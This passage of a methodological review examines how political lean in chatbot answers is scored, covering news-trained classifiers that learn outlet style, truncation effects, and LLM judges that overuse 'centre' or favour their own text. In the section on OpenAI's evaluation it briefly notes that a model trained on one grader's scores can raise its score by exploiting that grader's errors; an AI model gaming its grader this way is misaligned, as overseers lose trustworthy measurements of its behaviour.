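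This skill could account for nearly all of BERT's apparent success at predicting political lean. A model that identifies the outlet 80% of the time and then gives the outlet's label would be right about 78% of the time (0.80 × 0.97), not counting lucky guesses. BERT's accuracy was 79.8% when its training data included other articles from the test outlets. The table shows the results when Baly and colleagues held those 12 outlets out of training.

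| Method | Accuracy on the 1,200 test articles |
|---|---|
| BERT, test outlets seen in training | 79.8% |
| Always guess the most common class | 41.7% |
| BERT, test outlets held out | 36.8% |
| The same, with adversarial adaptation | 46.2% |
| The same, with triplet training | 51.4% |
| Triplet training plus followers' Twitter biographies | 72.0% |

On articles from outlets absent from its training data, BERT did worse than a program that gives every article the same label. Its macro-F1 was still higher, at 0.36 against 0.20, so it had learned something about politics, but not much. Holding out those outlets reduced the training set by only 14%, which can't plausibly explain such a large drop in performance.

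Adversarial adaptation adds a second classifier, which tries to name the outlet from the main model's internal representation of the article. The main model then trains on a combined loss:

loss = lean loss − λ × outlet loss

Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for making the outlet hard to identify. The factor λ sets the strength of this reward, and 0.7 worked best.

Triplet training uses the same kind of loss as POLITICS but chooses the articles differently. The positive article shares the anchor's lean but comes from another outlet, while the negative article comes from the anchor's outlet but has a different lean. A model that groups articles by their outlet's style therefore gets a high loss.

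Every triplet must contain at least one of the 1,080 articles whose label differs from their outlet's. Baly and colleagues made 35,017 triplets, so each of these articles appeared at least 32 times on average. If many of them are opinion columns, the model may partly have learned to tell columnists from reporters.

The largest gain came from adding the Twitter biographies of each outlet's followers. But the biographies gave 62.7% accuracy without any article text, so much of this success comes from knowing who follows the outlet. A chatbot's answer has no outlet or followers, so the relevant figure for scoring chatbots is the 51.4% accuracy that the model reached from text alone.

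Later researchers have made the test stricter and improved the remedies. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) merges outlets that belong to the same company, such as "CNN" and "CNN (Web News)", so that a model can't be trained on one and tested on the other. It also uses two test sets, which is sensible because a single unusual outlet can make up a twelfth of the test data. *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023) reports up to 73% accuracy on unseen publishers with a model that uses outside knowledge as well as the text.

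Language models prompted to classify text can also be swayed by its source. Haroon and colleagues had one classify YouTube videos by title, with and without the name of the channel. The model labeled a title with no evident politics "conservative" when the prompt named the channel as Newsmax, a conservative outlet. It changed its label for "Is capitalism actually broken?" from liberal to neutral when the prompt named TED-Ed, an educational channel.

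Testing a model on outlets left out of its training data can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, but doesn't identify the cue it uses. Researchers can test for a particular cue by changing one detail of a text and checking whether the label changes. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* with two models that detect loaded wording, which is a simpler task than scoring political lean. One was trained on about 3,000 sentences labelled by people, and the other on about 34,000 labelled by three LLMs.

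Changing the place names in a sentence should not affect either detector's label, and the labels stayed the same in 98% of cases for the human-trained detector and 97% for the LLM-trained one. Replacing one minority with another left fewer labels unchanged, at 90% and 85% respectively. Horych and colleagues also inserted loaded words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences, which should have changed the label to "biased". It did so in 41% of cases for the human-trained detector and 66% for the LLM-trained one.

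Both detectors had an F1 of 0.84 on an ordinary test set, so the usual accuracy figures would not have revealed these differences. A scorer of political lean needs similar checks. For example, replacing "Fox News" with "CNN" as the source of a quoted statistic should hardly change the score.

### Same data, opposite slants

When Trhlik and Stenetorp fine-tuned POLITICS and RoBERTa on the same articles, POLITICS erred towards the left on test samples and RoBERTa towards the right, so they averaged the two. Both models had the same labels, so the labels can't explain this difference. It may come from the models' earlier training, from their size, or from chance, since fine-tuning involves random choices. Baly and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so their results don't show how much slant chance alone can produce.

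An uneven training set can also give a model a slant. In the MBFC data that Hernandes and Corsi used, 1,162 sites are on the right and 556 are on the left. MBFC says this is because users mostly ask it to rate right-leaning sites. If a builder takes the same number of articles from each site, the model gets about twice as many right-wing examples as left-wing ones. The usual training loss is then lowest when the model gives "right" about twice the probability of "left" for a text with no useful clues.

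Even a moderate slant can distort a comparison of chatbots. Take an invented scorer with these error rates:

| | Scored left | Scored centre | Scored right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly left | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Truly centre | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Truly right | 10% | 30% | 60% |

This scorer would be 67% accurate on equal numbers of left, centre and right texts, well above the 51% that BERT reached on unfamiliar outlets. But it wrongly labels centrist texts as left-wing three times as often as it labels them right-wing, and it labels left-wing texts correctly more often than right-wing texts.

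Suppose 20% of chatbot A's answers are truly left-wing, 60% centrist and 20% right-wing. The share that the scorer labels left is:

0.20 × 80% + 0.60 × 30% + 0.20 × 10% = 36%

The same calculation gives the other shares and those for chatbot B, whose answers are 10% left-wing, 80% centrist and 10% right-wing. The net score is the share labelled right minus the share labelled left.

| | True left / centre / right | Scored left / centre / right | True net | Scored net |
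|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 / 60 / 20 | 36 / 45 / 19 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Chatbot B | 10 / 80 / 10 | 33 / 52.5 / 14.5 | 0 | −0.185 |

Both chatbots are balanced, but both appear to lean left, and the more centrist one appears further left. The reason becomes clear when the error rates are combined into one formula, where L, C and R are the true shares of left, centre and right answers:

scored net = 0.50 × R − 0.20 × C − 0.75 × L

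A chatbot that gave half left-wing and half right-wing answers would score −0.125, the average of 0.50 and −0.75. One that gave only centrist answers would score −0.20 and look further from neutral. So whenever a balanced chatbot replaces a pair of opposed partisan answers with two centrist ones, its score moves left. Subtracting one chatbot's score from another's doesn't remove the error, because the error depends on each chatbot's mix of answers.

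A company also couldn't rely on the scorer to make its chatbot neutral. If 60% of the answers stayed centrist, the chatbot would score zero only when about 34% of its answers were right-wing and 6% left-wing.

A scorer with mirror-image errors would give A +0.17 and B +0.185, so the direction in which both chatbots appear to lean could depend on which scorer is used. Averaging the two scorers would give the correct answer of zero, but only because their errors are exactly opposite. If the second scorer's slant were half as large, the averages would be about −0.04 for A and −0.05 for B. Instead of averaging, a tester who knows the error rates can calculate the true shares from the scored ones, if rates measured on news also hold for chatbot answers.

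## What happens when a news-trained scorer reads chatbot answers

Error rates measured on news probably don't hold for chatbot answers. Trhlik and Stenetorp note that trained classifiers often perform poorly on out-of-distribution text, meaning text whose kind, topic or period was absent from the training data. A chatbot answer can differ from the training articles in all three ways.

### How an answer differs from an article

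Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the minimum wage. A newspaper report on the subject would probably open with an event, such as a vote, and quote a senator and a restaurant owner. The chatbot responds to the question itself. It hedges ("economists disagree about the size of the effect"), lists arguments for and against, and usually quotes nobody. It may instead refuse to answer.

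Two-sided answers are common, but some chatbots give many more of them than others. In a Washington Post test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini overwhelmingly offered both sides, while ChatGPT often presented left-leaning arguments. A scorer that handles two-sided text badly would therefore make more errors on Gemini than on ChatGPT.

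| Feature of a chatbot answer | Found in news training data? | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to a user's question | Almost never | Unknown |
| Hedges | Often, in analysis and explainers | Perhaps a pull towards the centre |
| Sets out both sides in turn | Sometimes, but with no label of its own | Depends on wording and order |
| Refuses | Never | Arbitrary |
| Quotes nobody | Mainly in opinion pieces | May look like partisan commentary |
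| Keeps one style on every topic | Only within a single outlet | May push every answer the same way |

The right-hand column is inferred from how classifiers work, as researchers don't appear to have measured these effects separately. The effect in the last row is probably the most troublesome. Classifiers can recognise an outlet by its style, and a chatbot also has its own style, including its headings and tone. If that style resembles a particular newspaper's, the scorer may assign that newspaper's lean to every answer. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce this error, and two chatbots with identical politics but different styles can get different scores.

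Label schemes designed for model answers have categories that news labels lack. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) uses one code for text that is neutral or gives both pros and cons, and separate codes for text that is about 90% negative or entirely negative about a political subject. It also has a code for text that refuses to engage, a category missing from scorers that have only left, centre and right labels.

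Topics also go out of date. The articles in the Baly set appeared between July 2012 and June 2020, according to *The explanation makes sense*, so a scorer trained on them has no examples about the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling or the 2024 election. Newer benchmarks include more recent articles but no chatbot answers. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, compared ways of adapting language models on ten datasets in five languages, all of them made up of news or tweets.

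### What truncation removes

Volf and Simko lowered the input limit from the usual 512 tokens to 256, or about 175 words, which halved the training time without measurably reducing performance. They suggest that the political leaning of most texts is evident from the beginning. That is plausible for partisan news, but it doesn't hold for a chatbot answer that presents one side and then the other.

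An invented 600-word answer on raising the minimum wage has a 50-word introduction, 250 words of arguments in favour, 250 words against and a 50-word conclusion.

| Input limit | Words in favour | Words against |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 250 |
| 512 tokens | 250 | 50 |
| 256 tokens | 125 | 0 |

With the lower limit, the scorer receives a one-sided case for a left-wing policy. If the user had asked whether to abolish the minimum wage, and the chatbot had again started with the arguments in favour, the one-sided case would have been for a right-wing policy. The measured lean of a balanced chatbot can therefore depend on how testers word their questions. Splitting long answers into pieces and averaging the scores would avoid this. Asking for shorter answers would too, but a chatbot may leave out different things when it has less space.

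### Volf and Simko's benchmark

Volf and Simko tested how well scorers trained on one kind of text work on another. Their 12 datasets are all in English and about US politics. Seven contain news, and the others contain politicians' tweets, party platforms, podcast descriptions and two sets of statements written by GPT-4. None contains chatbot answers to users' questions.

They first tested nine models that other people had published, on up to 1,000 texts from each dataset. One was a version of DeBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, fine-tuned on the Baly articles with their AllSides labels. Its F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65 on those articles but only 15 on a set of short GPT-4 statements. Another model, trained on the GPT-4 statements, scored 82 on them but 17 on the Baly articles.

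On unfamiliar text, the two models scored 15 and 17, below the chance level of about 33. Such scores would be expected if each model gave nearly every text the same label, since a scorer that always gives the same label gets an average F1 of about 17 when the three classes are equally common. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the models mistook left for right. A scorer that gave nearly all chatbot answers the same label would assign every chatbot about the same lean.

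Volf and Simko next fine-tuned four models themselves, on about 2,000 texts from one dataset at a time. They tested each model on unused texts from that dataset and on all the other datasets. POLITICS did best, but its average F1 across the seven datasets with a centre class fell from 81.1 on the dataset it was trained on to 46.4 on the others. BERT's fell from 71.3 to 37.9, barely above chance. The real drop may be larger, because three of the seven datasets share thousands of articles, so some test texts from the other datasets may have been in the training data.

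The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of text. Volf and Simko excluded two of the overlapping datasets, trained on nine of the remaining ten, and tested on the tenth.

| Model and training data | Average F1 on familiar datasets | Average F1 on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| POLITICS, one dataset (three classes) | 81.1 | 46.4 |
| POLITICS, nine datasets | 84.9 | 64.1 |
| Large DeBERTa, nine datasets | 75.4 | 66.2 |

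Wider training data helped, but by less than the table suggests, because the last two rows include five datasets without a centre class, on which guessing scores about 50. On the five left-out datasets with all three classes, POLITICS averaged 54 and the large DeBERTa 50. Even these scores are inflated, because Volf and Simko chose the best version of each model using labelled texts from the left-out dataset, which a tester with unlabelled chatbot answers can't do.

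Volf and Simko then trained a final large DeBERTa on all ten datasets and published it. Its average F1 is 87.2 on held-back texts from those same datasets. They acknowledge that only new data can show how well it works on other text, so users shouldn't expect the same accuracy on chatbot answers.

There is no good reason to expect an F1 of 15 either. The GPT-4 statements in that test average 11 words, so a scorer has very little text to judge, and GPT-4 produced their labels along with the text. The same DeBERTa scored 75 on the other set of GPT-4 statements, which average 62 words and are all labelled left or right, and 80 on podcast descriptions, which also have two classes. Machine authorship alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, and the short length or the centre class seems a better explanation. A scorer may do well on a long partisan essay by a chatbot and still fail on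 hedged, balanced answers, which matter most in a test of neutrality.

### Text with no politics in it

A news-trained scorer has to divide its probability among left, centre and right even when the text isn't political, such as a soup recipe. Volf and Simko call the output undefined in such cases. The scorer still returns a number, which may depend on stray words, style or the mix of classes in the training data. These numbers needn't average to zero, so a large collection of non-political answers can appear to lean left or right.

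A filter for political content removes non-political texts before scoring. Volf and Simko tested three existing filters on texts from 30 datasets, which included recipes, film reviews and everyday dialogues as well as politics. The best was Political DEBATE, a classifier that decides which of several statements fits a text. It chose correctly between "This text is about politics" and its opposite 90.4% of the time. Recognising politics also seems to transfer better to new datasets than recognising a political lean. When Volf and Simko trained BERT as a filter, its average F1 was 97.6 on familiar datasets and 93.3 on datasets left out of training.

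How much a filter helps depends on how many of the answers are political. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 answers from ordinary conversations, of which 200 are political and balanced, with an average score of zero. The scorer gives the other 800 an average of −0.30. Without a filter, the overall average is −0.24. A filter that is right 90% of the time for both kinds keeps 180 political answers and 80 non-political ones, and the average becomes:

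(180 × 0 + 80 × −0.30) / 260 = −0.09

The filter removes most of the false lean, but nearly a third of the remaining answers still have no politics in them. This problem is much smaller for testers who send only political questions.

Volf and Simko define political text by its topic, so even a perfect filter of this kind would keep some text that has no lean to measure, such as a plain explanation of how the Electoral College works. They would prefer a filter that detects political opinions, but lack the finely labelled data to train one. Political DEBATE discards political text more often than it keeps non-political text, and changing the threshold has little effect because the model's confidence exceeds 0.99 in 90% of cases.

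Refusals need separate treatment. "I can't help with that" has no political content, so a filter may discard it, but refusing to discuss one party's policies could be evidence of bias. Chen (2025), in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, excluded refusals from the overall bias scores of six models. One of them, DeepSeek Chat, answered only 12.7% of 300 prompts, or about 38. Its score describes only those answers and isn't comparable with the scores of models that answered nearly every prompt. It would be better to count refusals for each topic first and report them alongside the scores.

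### Tests on text that models wrote

A direct test would run a news-trained scorer on full chatbot answers and compare its scores with human labels for the same answers. Searches found no such test.

The closest evidence comes from *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025), which tested a general-purpose classifier rather than a news-trained one. The researchers had 11 language models respond to 89 political statements, with 30 variations of each prompt and three runs per variation, which produced 88,110 answers. The classifier labelled each answer as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing with it, neutral or unrelated. They first tried BART-Large, a model trained on general sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its performance was unsatisfactory on 264 answers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. Fine-tuning it on 1,320 other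 answers from the same models roughly doubled its macro-F1, to 0.93.

That figure covers only answers on which the classifier was at least 90% confident. Faulborn and colleagues discarded the rest, about a third of the answers. If hedged answers are harder to classify, many of them may be in the discarded third, which would make the models look more opinionated than they are. Agreement with a given statement is also easier to detect than a political lean. Still, the large improvement is good evidence that a classifier should train on the kind of text it will score. The 1,320 labelled answers are also a modest number for anyone who plans to score tens of thousands.

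Other testers have relied on far weaker checks. Chen tried a similar general-purpose classifier on 12 paragraphs, each typical of one ideology, and it rated nearly all of them above 0.95 for the correct ideology. But such paragraphs presumably contain little of the hedging and balance that make chatbot answers hard to classify, so this result is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy on the 1,800 answers in the study.

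Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, compared an automated bias detector with human readers. They had GPT-4o edit 11 news articles and write a new article on the same topic as each. Six readers rated all three versions from −3 (left) to +3 (right) without knowing which was which. According to the readers' ratings, GPT-4o tended to move articles towards the middle. Its edits shifted left-leaning articles to the right by a median of 0.71 points and right-leaning ones to the left by 0.75, though only the first shift was statistically significant.

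The detector was a language model prompted to rate texts, so the study doesn't test a news-trained classifier. It matched the readers' political ratings for only 21% of texts, with an F1 of 0.32. It was fairly accurate on right-leaning articles but rated almost every neutral article as left-leaning. Its ratings also seemed to depend more on the words in an article than on what the article said about them. One article dismissed sexism and racism as fictional and another explained why both are wrong, yet the detector gave the two articles the same rating. A scorer with that weakness would have trouble rating answers from a chatbot that repeats both sides' vocabulary to describe their views.

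These results are tentative because they come from 11 articles and a convenience sample of six readers. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi also report a single accuracy figure for all three versions combined, so it is unclear whether machine-written text was harder to rate than the human originals.

A larger study, *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), also found a drift towards the centre. Nine language models summarised 1,000 articles from the Baly set, sometimes with instructions to write from the left or the right. When a summary missed its intended lean, the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, usually labelled it "centre". Gemini may have caused part of this pattern, since it also overused "centre" when it classified the original articles. But readers in the smaller study noticed a similar shift, so some of the drift is probably real. If so, model-written text contains fewer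 of the partisan cues that a scorer learned from newspapers.

### ChatGPT and Bard as newspapers

An early attempt to score chatbot text with a classifier trained on news articles shows how fragile the results can be. In *Multilingual Coarse Political Stance Classification of Media*, España-Bonet (2023) asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) to write newspaper articles on 101 subjects, such as abortion and housing prices. These articles should have suited the classifier better than ordinary chatbot answers, because they imitated the news articles it was trained on.

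For English, España-Bonet collected articles from 47 US newspapers and gave each article its newspaper's rating, left or right. She used topic keywords to remove sport and other sections with little politics, which cut the English collection by 31%. She then trained one classifier on the English articles and another on the English, German and Spanish articles together. The table gives the percentage of English articles that each classifier labelled "left". Neither of the two newspapers in the table was in the training data. She collected two sets of articles from each chatbot in August.

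| Source | English classifier | Multilingual classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Slate (left-wing) | 82 | 81 |
| The National Pulse (right-wing) | 11 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 75 | 93 |
| ChatGPT, May 2023 | 26 | 40 |
| ChatGPT, August 2023 | 54 and 52 | 85 and 85 |
| Bard, August 2023 | 57 and 61 | 75 and 82 |

España-Bonet concluded from the English classifier that ChatGPT had moved from left to right and then to neutral within six months. The multilingual classifier also showed a move to the right in May, but it put the August version as far left as Slate. The two classifiers had given almost the same results for the newspapers, so a test on news wouldn't have revealed their disagreement about ChatGPT.

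The swing in May might have had little to do with politics. The May version of ChatGPT wrote much longer articles and laid them out with spaces for the author's name, the date and the city. España-Bonet ruled out length as the cause because the training data contained more right-wing than left-wing articles at both the February and May lengths, yet the classifier had labelled most of the February articles "left". Her check didn't cover the new layout, which may have looked more like the right-wing newspapers in the training data.

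The August result is also ambiguous. Without a neutral class, the classifier had to call every article left or right, so an even split could mean that ChatGPT wrote neutral articles or that it wrote equal numbers of left and right ones. España-Bonet acknowledges that her method can't recognise an unbiased article. She also notes that a classifier needs training data similar in style to the generated text, and she planned a stylistic analysis to check whether hers was.

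Disagreements between methods can be even larger when a centre class is available. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024), the model behind ChatGPT continued the openings of political articles, then labelled about 70% of its own continuations "centre". The paper's other methods, such as giving each continuation the label of the most similar reference text, put around 15% in that class. The researchers suspect that the model tends to rate its own writing as objective.

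## Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge avoids several of these problems because it needs only written instructions, not labelled news. The instructions can define categories that news labels lack, such as a balanced answer or a refusal. An LLM judge can also usually handle long answers. Kennedy and colleagues gave theirs up to 12,000 characters per text, about six times what the usual 512-token limit allows.

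The judge's instructions, or rubric, determine what the score can show. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models for bias between countries in international conflicts, asks its judge to score pairs of answers from 0 to 3 on five kinds of bias and to support each score with quotations. The judge also names the country that any inconsistency favours and records whether each answer refuses the task fully, partly or not at all. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), the judge may return only 0 or 1, which stand for the two options in a question, or 2, which covers texts that are neutral, apply a claim equally to both options, or find too little information to choose. A model that weighs both options therefore gets the same score as one that declines to choose.

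### OpenAI's evaluation of ChatGPT

In its October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI used an LLM judge on its own chatbots. The evaluation has about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and from cultural disputes, such as those over gender roles and parenting. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged, with each pair split between liberal and conservative. On the US border, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use the military.

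The judge, which OpenAI calls a grader, is GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested. It assesses each answer on five "axes" of bias and then gives a final score from 0 to 1. The table shows the axes applied to the invented tax answer.

| Axis | What the grader penalises | The tax answer |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example with scare quotes | Passes |
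| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance | Passes, if the question was neutral |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | Arguably fails, by stating that high earners "can afford it" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate viewpoint or omitting others | Fails |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Passes |

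OpenAI reports that its two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than those of its older models, o3 and GPT-4o, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 and 0.107. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation.

Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This is hard to interpret because the questions differ in more than political slant. In the border example, the liberal question accuses the government of racism, while the conservative one proposes a policy. Some of the difference in bias may come from how OpenAI wrote the questions.

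OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers presumably have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of all answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones. The estimate also depends on how many biased answers the grader misses.

OpenAI staff used their reference answers to "validate" the grader during development, but those answers had also guided the rubric, so they aren't an independent check. OpenAI's post gives no accuracy figure or measure of agreement with human raters, and it includes only a simplified version of the grader's instructions. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published later results or a fuller validation.

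The missing validation matters because the 30 percent improvement over the older models is only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slight leniency by GPT-5 thinking towards answers in its own style could account for the whole difference. The post contains no evidence of such leniency, but a second grader from another company would have been an easy check. A second grader would also be useful because OpenAI wanted the evaluation to help train its models, and a model trained on one grader's scores can improve its own score by exploiting that grader's errors.

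### Which way judges lean

Much of the early evidence on judges' slant concerns GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. In 2024, *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* compared GPT-3.5's labels with reference labels for two sets of news articles. In one set, the model labelled 60.5% of left-wing articles "centre", about six percentage points more than the share of right-wing articles it labelled that way. A judge that labels left-wing text "centre" more often than right-wing text understates left-wing bias.

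The slant varied by topic. For articles that criticised DACA, a programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children, the gap was 29 points in the same direction. For articles about media coverage of the Trump administration, it was 58 points in the opposite direction. Each topic had fewer than 100 articles, so chance may explain some of this variation. Still, a judge's average slant could depend heavily on which topics a tester chooses.

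The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for an unbiased answer. This cut the overall gap from six points to one, but the model's recall on partisan articles fell from 15.4% to 6.7%. The instruction is a poor way to remove a slant because it seems to have made the model more reluctant to call anything partisan.

Newer models still label too many articles "centre". Kennedy and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 12,000 articles from the Baly set, split equally between left, centre and right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 48.0% of the reference labels and GPT-5 matched 47.5%, while guessing would match about 33%. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B matched 40.8%, but its errors were different, as it tended to place articles further right than their reference labels. Most of the commercial models largely agreed with each other, so a second commercial judge may repeat the first one's mistakes.

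A judge can match AllSides labels poorly and still be accurate, since many of those labels probably describe the outlet rather than the article. When Haroon and colleagues gave GPT-4o each article's title and body without the outlet's name, it matched 55% of AllSides labels but 75% of Ad Fontes labels. Much of the disagreement in Kennedy and colleagues' results could therefore come from the labels.

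Judges are not all biased in the same direction. GPT-3.5's main error would hide a chatbot's left-wing lean, whereas the errors that Sakhawat and colleagues found would exaggerate it.

Judges can also agree closely while sharing a slant. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) scored eight models in political role-play on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the reverse of the signed score. Its three judges, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed closely but gave a balanced control text an average of +15.5. Seven of the eight models scored between +25 and +39. If the control text's score is the true neutral point, those models lean left by only 9 to 23 points.

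That correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced text. The rubric may also cause some of the apparent slant. Judges rate ten traits, half liberal and half conservative, and the rubric appears to count "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal. A balanced answer is likely to score highly on that trait even if the judge has no slant.

Judges can report very different failure rates even when they agree on the overall pattern. *Clash of Languages* used three judges from different developers to apply Anthropic's paired-prompt method to the same texts. They rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, so the strictest judge found about five times as many failures as the most lenient one. But all three found the failures concentrated on the same topics and in the same direction. This suggests that a judge is more reliable for finding where a model is uneven than for measuring how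 often. Percentages from studies with different judges aren't comparable.

### When a model judges its own text

OpenAI's choice of grader raises the question of whether a model can fairly judge its own answers. Trhlik and Stenetorp studied this in 2024 with five language models as judges. Each judge labelled human-written news articles and the versions that language models had generated from their summaries, with left counting as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1. The researchers calculated how far each judge's average label shifted between the human and generated articles, then compared the judges:

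classification bias = this judge's shift − average shift across all judges

If one judge reports a shift of −0.10 and the average is −0.30, that judge's classification bias is +0.20, towards the right. The formula removes any slant that affects human and generated articles equally. It also removes any error that all five judges share, so a judge with zero bias can still be inaccurate.

Each model rated the articles from all the models as leaning one way, and its own as leaning further that way. Llama 2-Chat, for example, rated the generated articles as further right than the other judges did, especially its own. But the study's trained classifiers had placed Llama 2-Chat among the three most left-leaning models. A tester who relied on Llama 2-Chat's ratings of its own articles would have underestimated its left-wing lean or missed it.

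Trhlik and Stenetorp suggest that models recognise their own writing to a limited extent. But a judge might react more strongly to phrases it often uses itself without recognising the text as its own. The five judges are all out of date, so the effect may differ in size in current models, but the risk is still easy to reduce.

*Poli-Bias* uses Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge and tests no Anthropic models, so the judge never scores answers from its own model family. A second judge from another developer, GLM-4.7, rescored every pair and produced consistent rankings. Other recent studies are less strict. *Clash of Languages* audited three candidate judges and chose Gemini-3-Flash because it had the lowest self-grading bias, but that model also wrote some of the texts. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro labelled summaries from nine models, including its own. Khetan and Khetan averaged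 three judges, which reduces the effect of one judge's favouritism but does not remove it.

### What a source's name does to the label

Haroon and colleagues' YouTube tests showed that a judge's label can change when the prompt names the source. In one case, naming Newsmax changed the label from liberal to conservative for a title about a Democratic bill to keep Donald Trump from office. For news articles, GPT-4o matched 50% of AllSides labels from the titles alone and 74% when the researchers added the outlets' names.

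The clearest evidence comes from 408 non-political YouTube videos posted by news channels. Their reference labels were based on the politics of the Twitter users who shared such videos, and their titles gave little sign of a lean. When given the channel's name, GPT-4o labelled 58% of the "liberal" videos liberal, up from 34% without it, and 88% of the "conservative" videos conservative, up from 68%. It probably improved its measured accuracy by using the channel's reputation. It also mislabelled 14% of neutral videos as liberal, up from 5%.

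The channel's name had less effect on GPT-4o's ratings of political videos from non-news channels, probably because it had learned little about those channels. This supports the idea that the model draws on what it has learned about a source.

Some of that knowledge may come directly from the rating firms. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, had three models rate news outlets by name alone. For 27 American outlets, the models' ratings correlated at 0.83 to 0.85 with MBFC's, 0.72 to 0.76 with Democrats' and 0.67 to 0.70 with Republicans'. Two of the models sometimes cited MBFC or AllSides in their explanations, so they may have memorised the ratings. A slant in a firm's ratings could then affect a judge even if nobody deliberately trained it on them.

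A chatbot's name could have a similar effect. A judge might expect right-wing answers from Grok, for example, and read an ambiguous sentence as right-wing. Testers should therefore remove the names of chatbots and their developers before scoring, and any passages where a chatbot identifies itself. This takes very little effort, though it won't help if the judge recognises the chatbot's style.

### The Media Bias Detector

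In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) describe how their judge compares with people in much more detail than OpenAI does. Their system collects articles from the home pages of major news sites and uses GPT-4o to label them. The 2024 dataset has more than 140,000 articles from ten publishers, and the system now covers 21.

GPT-4o first writes an analysis of each article's political lean, then scores it from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). It receives no information about the publisher. In an earlier version of *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) say they also deleted mentions of the publisher from the text unless they were part of the story. The researchers argue that writing the analysis first makes the scores more consistent, but it may not make them more accurate. When Haroon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step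 about YouTube videos, its accuracy fell from 64% to 62%.

To check the scores, three doctoral students in communication rated 50 articles independently. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Comparison | Correlation for lean | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One student with another | 0.756 | 0.602 to 0.875 |
| GPT-4o with a student | 0.800 | 0.682 to 0.890 |

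GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it can rank news articles roughly as trained readers would. But the sample probably makes the task look easier than it usually is, because the researchers chose articles from across the full range of lean and tone. Raters can agree more easily on the order of articles at −5, 0 and +5 than at −1, 0 and +1, and many chatbot answers are likely to fall in the narrower range.

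As with the rating firms, a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant slant. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the model and the human raters may both be biased. The researchers have no unbiased reference point, so they compare publishers with each other instead of giving articles or publishers a "bias score."

The system doesn't rate the lean of individual sentences because such ratings didn't appear reliable, so scores for one-sentence chatbot answers may be unreliable too. The validation covers only news articles, so a tester who used the same prompt on chatbot answers would need to check it again.

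### Judges and news-trained classifiers compared

| | News-trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Labelled articles and training | A written rubric |
| Cost of each score | Very low | Higher, especially with a commercial model |
| Repeatability | Normally the same score every time | Small differences between runs |
| Version changes | The builder can keep the same model | A provider may change or withdraw the model |
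| Explanation | Class probabilities only | Written reasons, which may be incomplete |
| Typical errors | Outlet style, old topics, truncated text | Overuse of "centre", source names, its own text |

The cost of a judge depends on the scale of the project. Haider and colleagues collect the top 30 articles from each home page but label only 20 to save money. Few chatbot comparisons need as many scores as that project, so a judge will often cost little compared with human labels. Cost matters more for a company that wants to monitor millions of conversations.

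Judges' scores are fairly repeatable. Haider and colleagues ran their prompt five times on 50 articles and got identical lean scores for 35 of them. Scores for the other 15 nearly always stayed within a point of their average. Wenzel Neves and colleagues repeated each prompt ten times at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to minimise randomness. On average, 87% to 98% of a model's responses matched its most common one, depending on the model. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but does not remove a slant that appears in every run.

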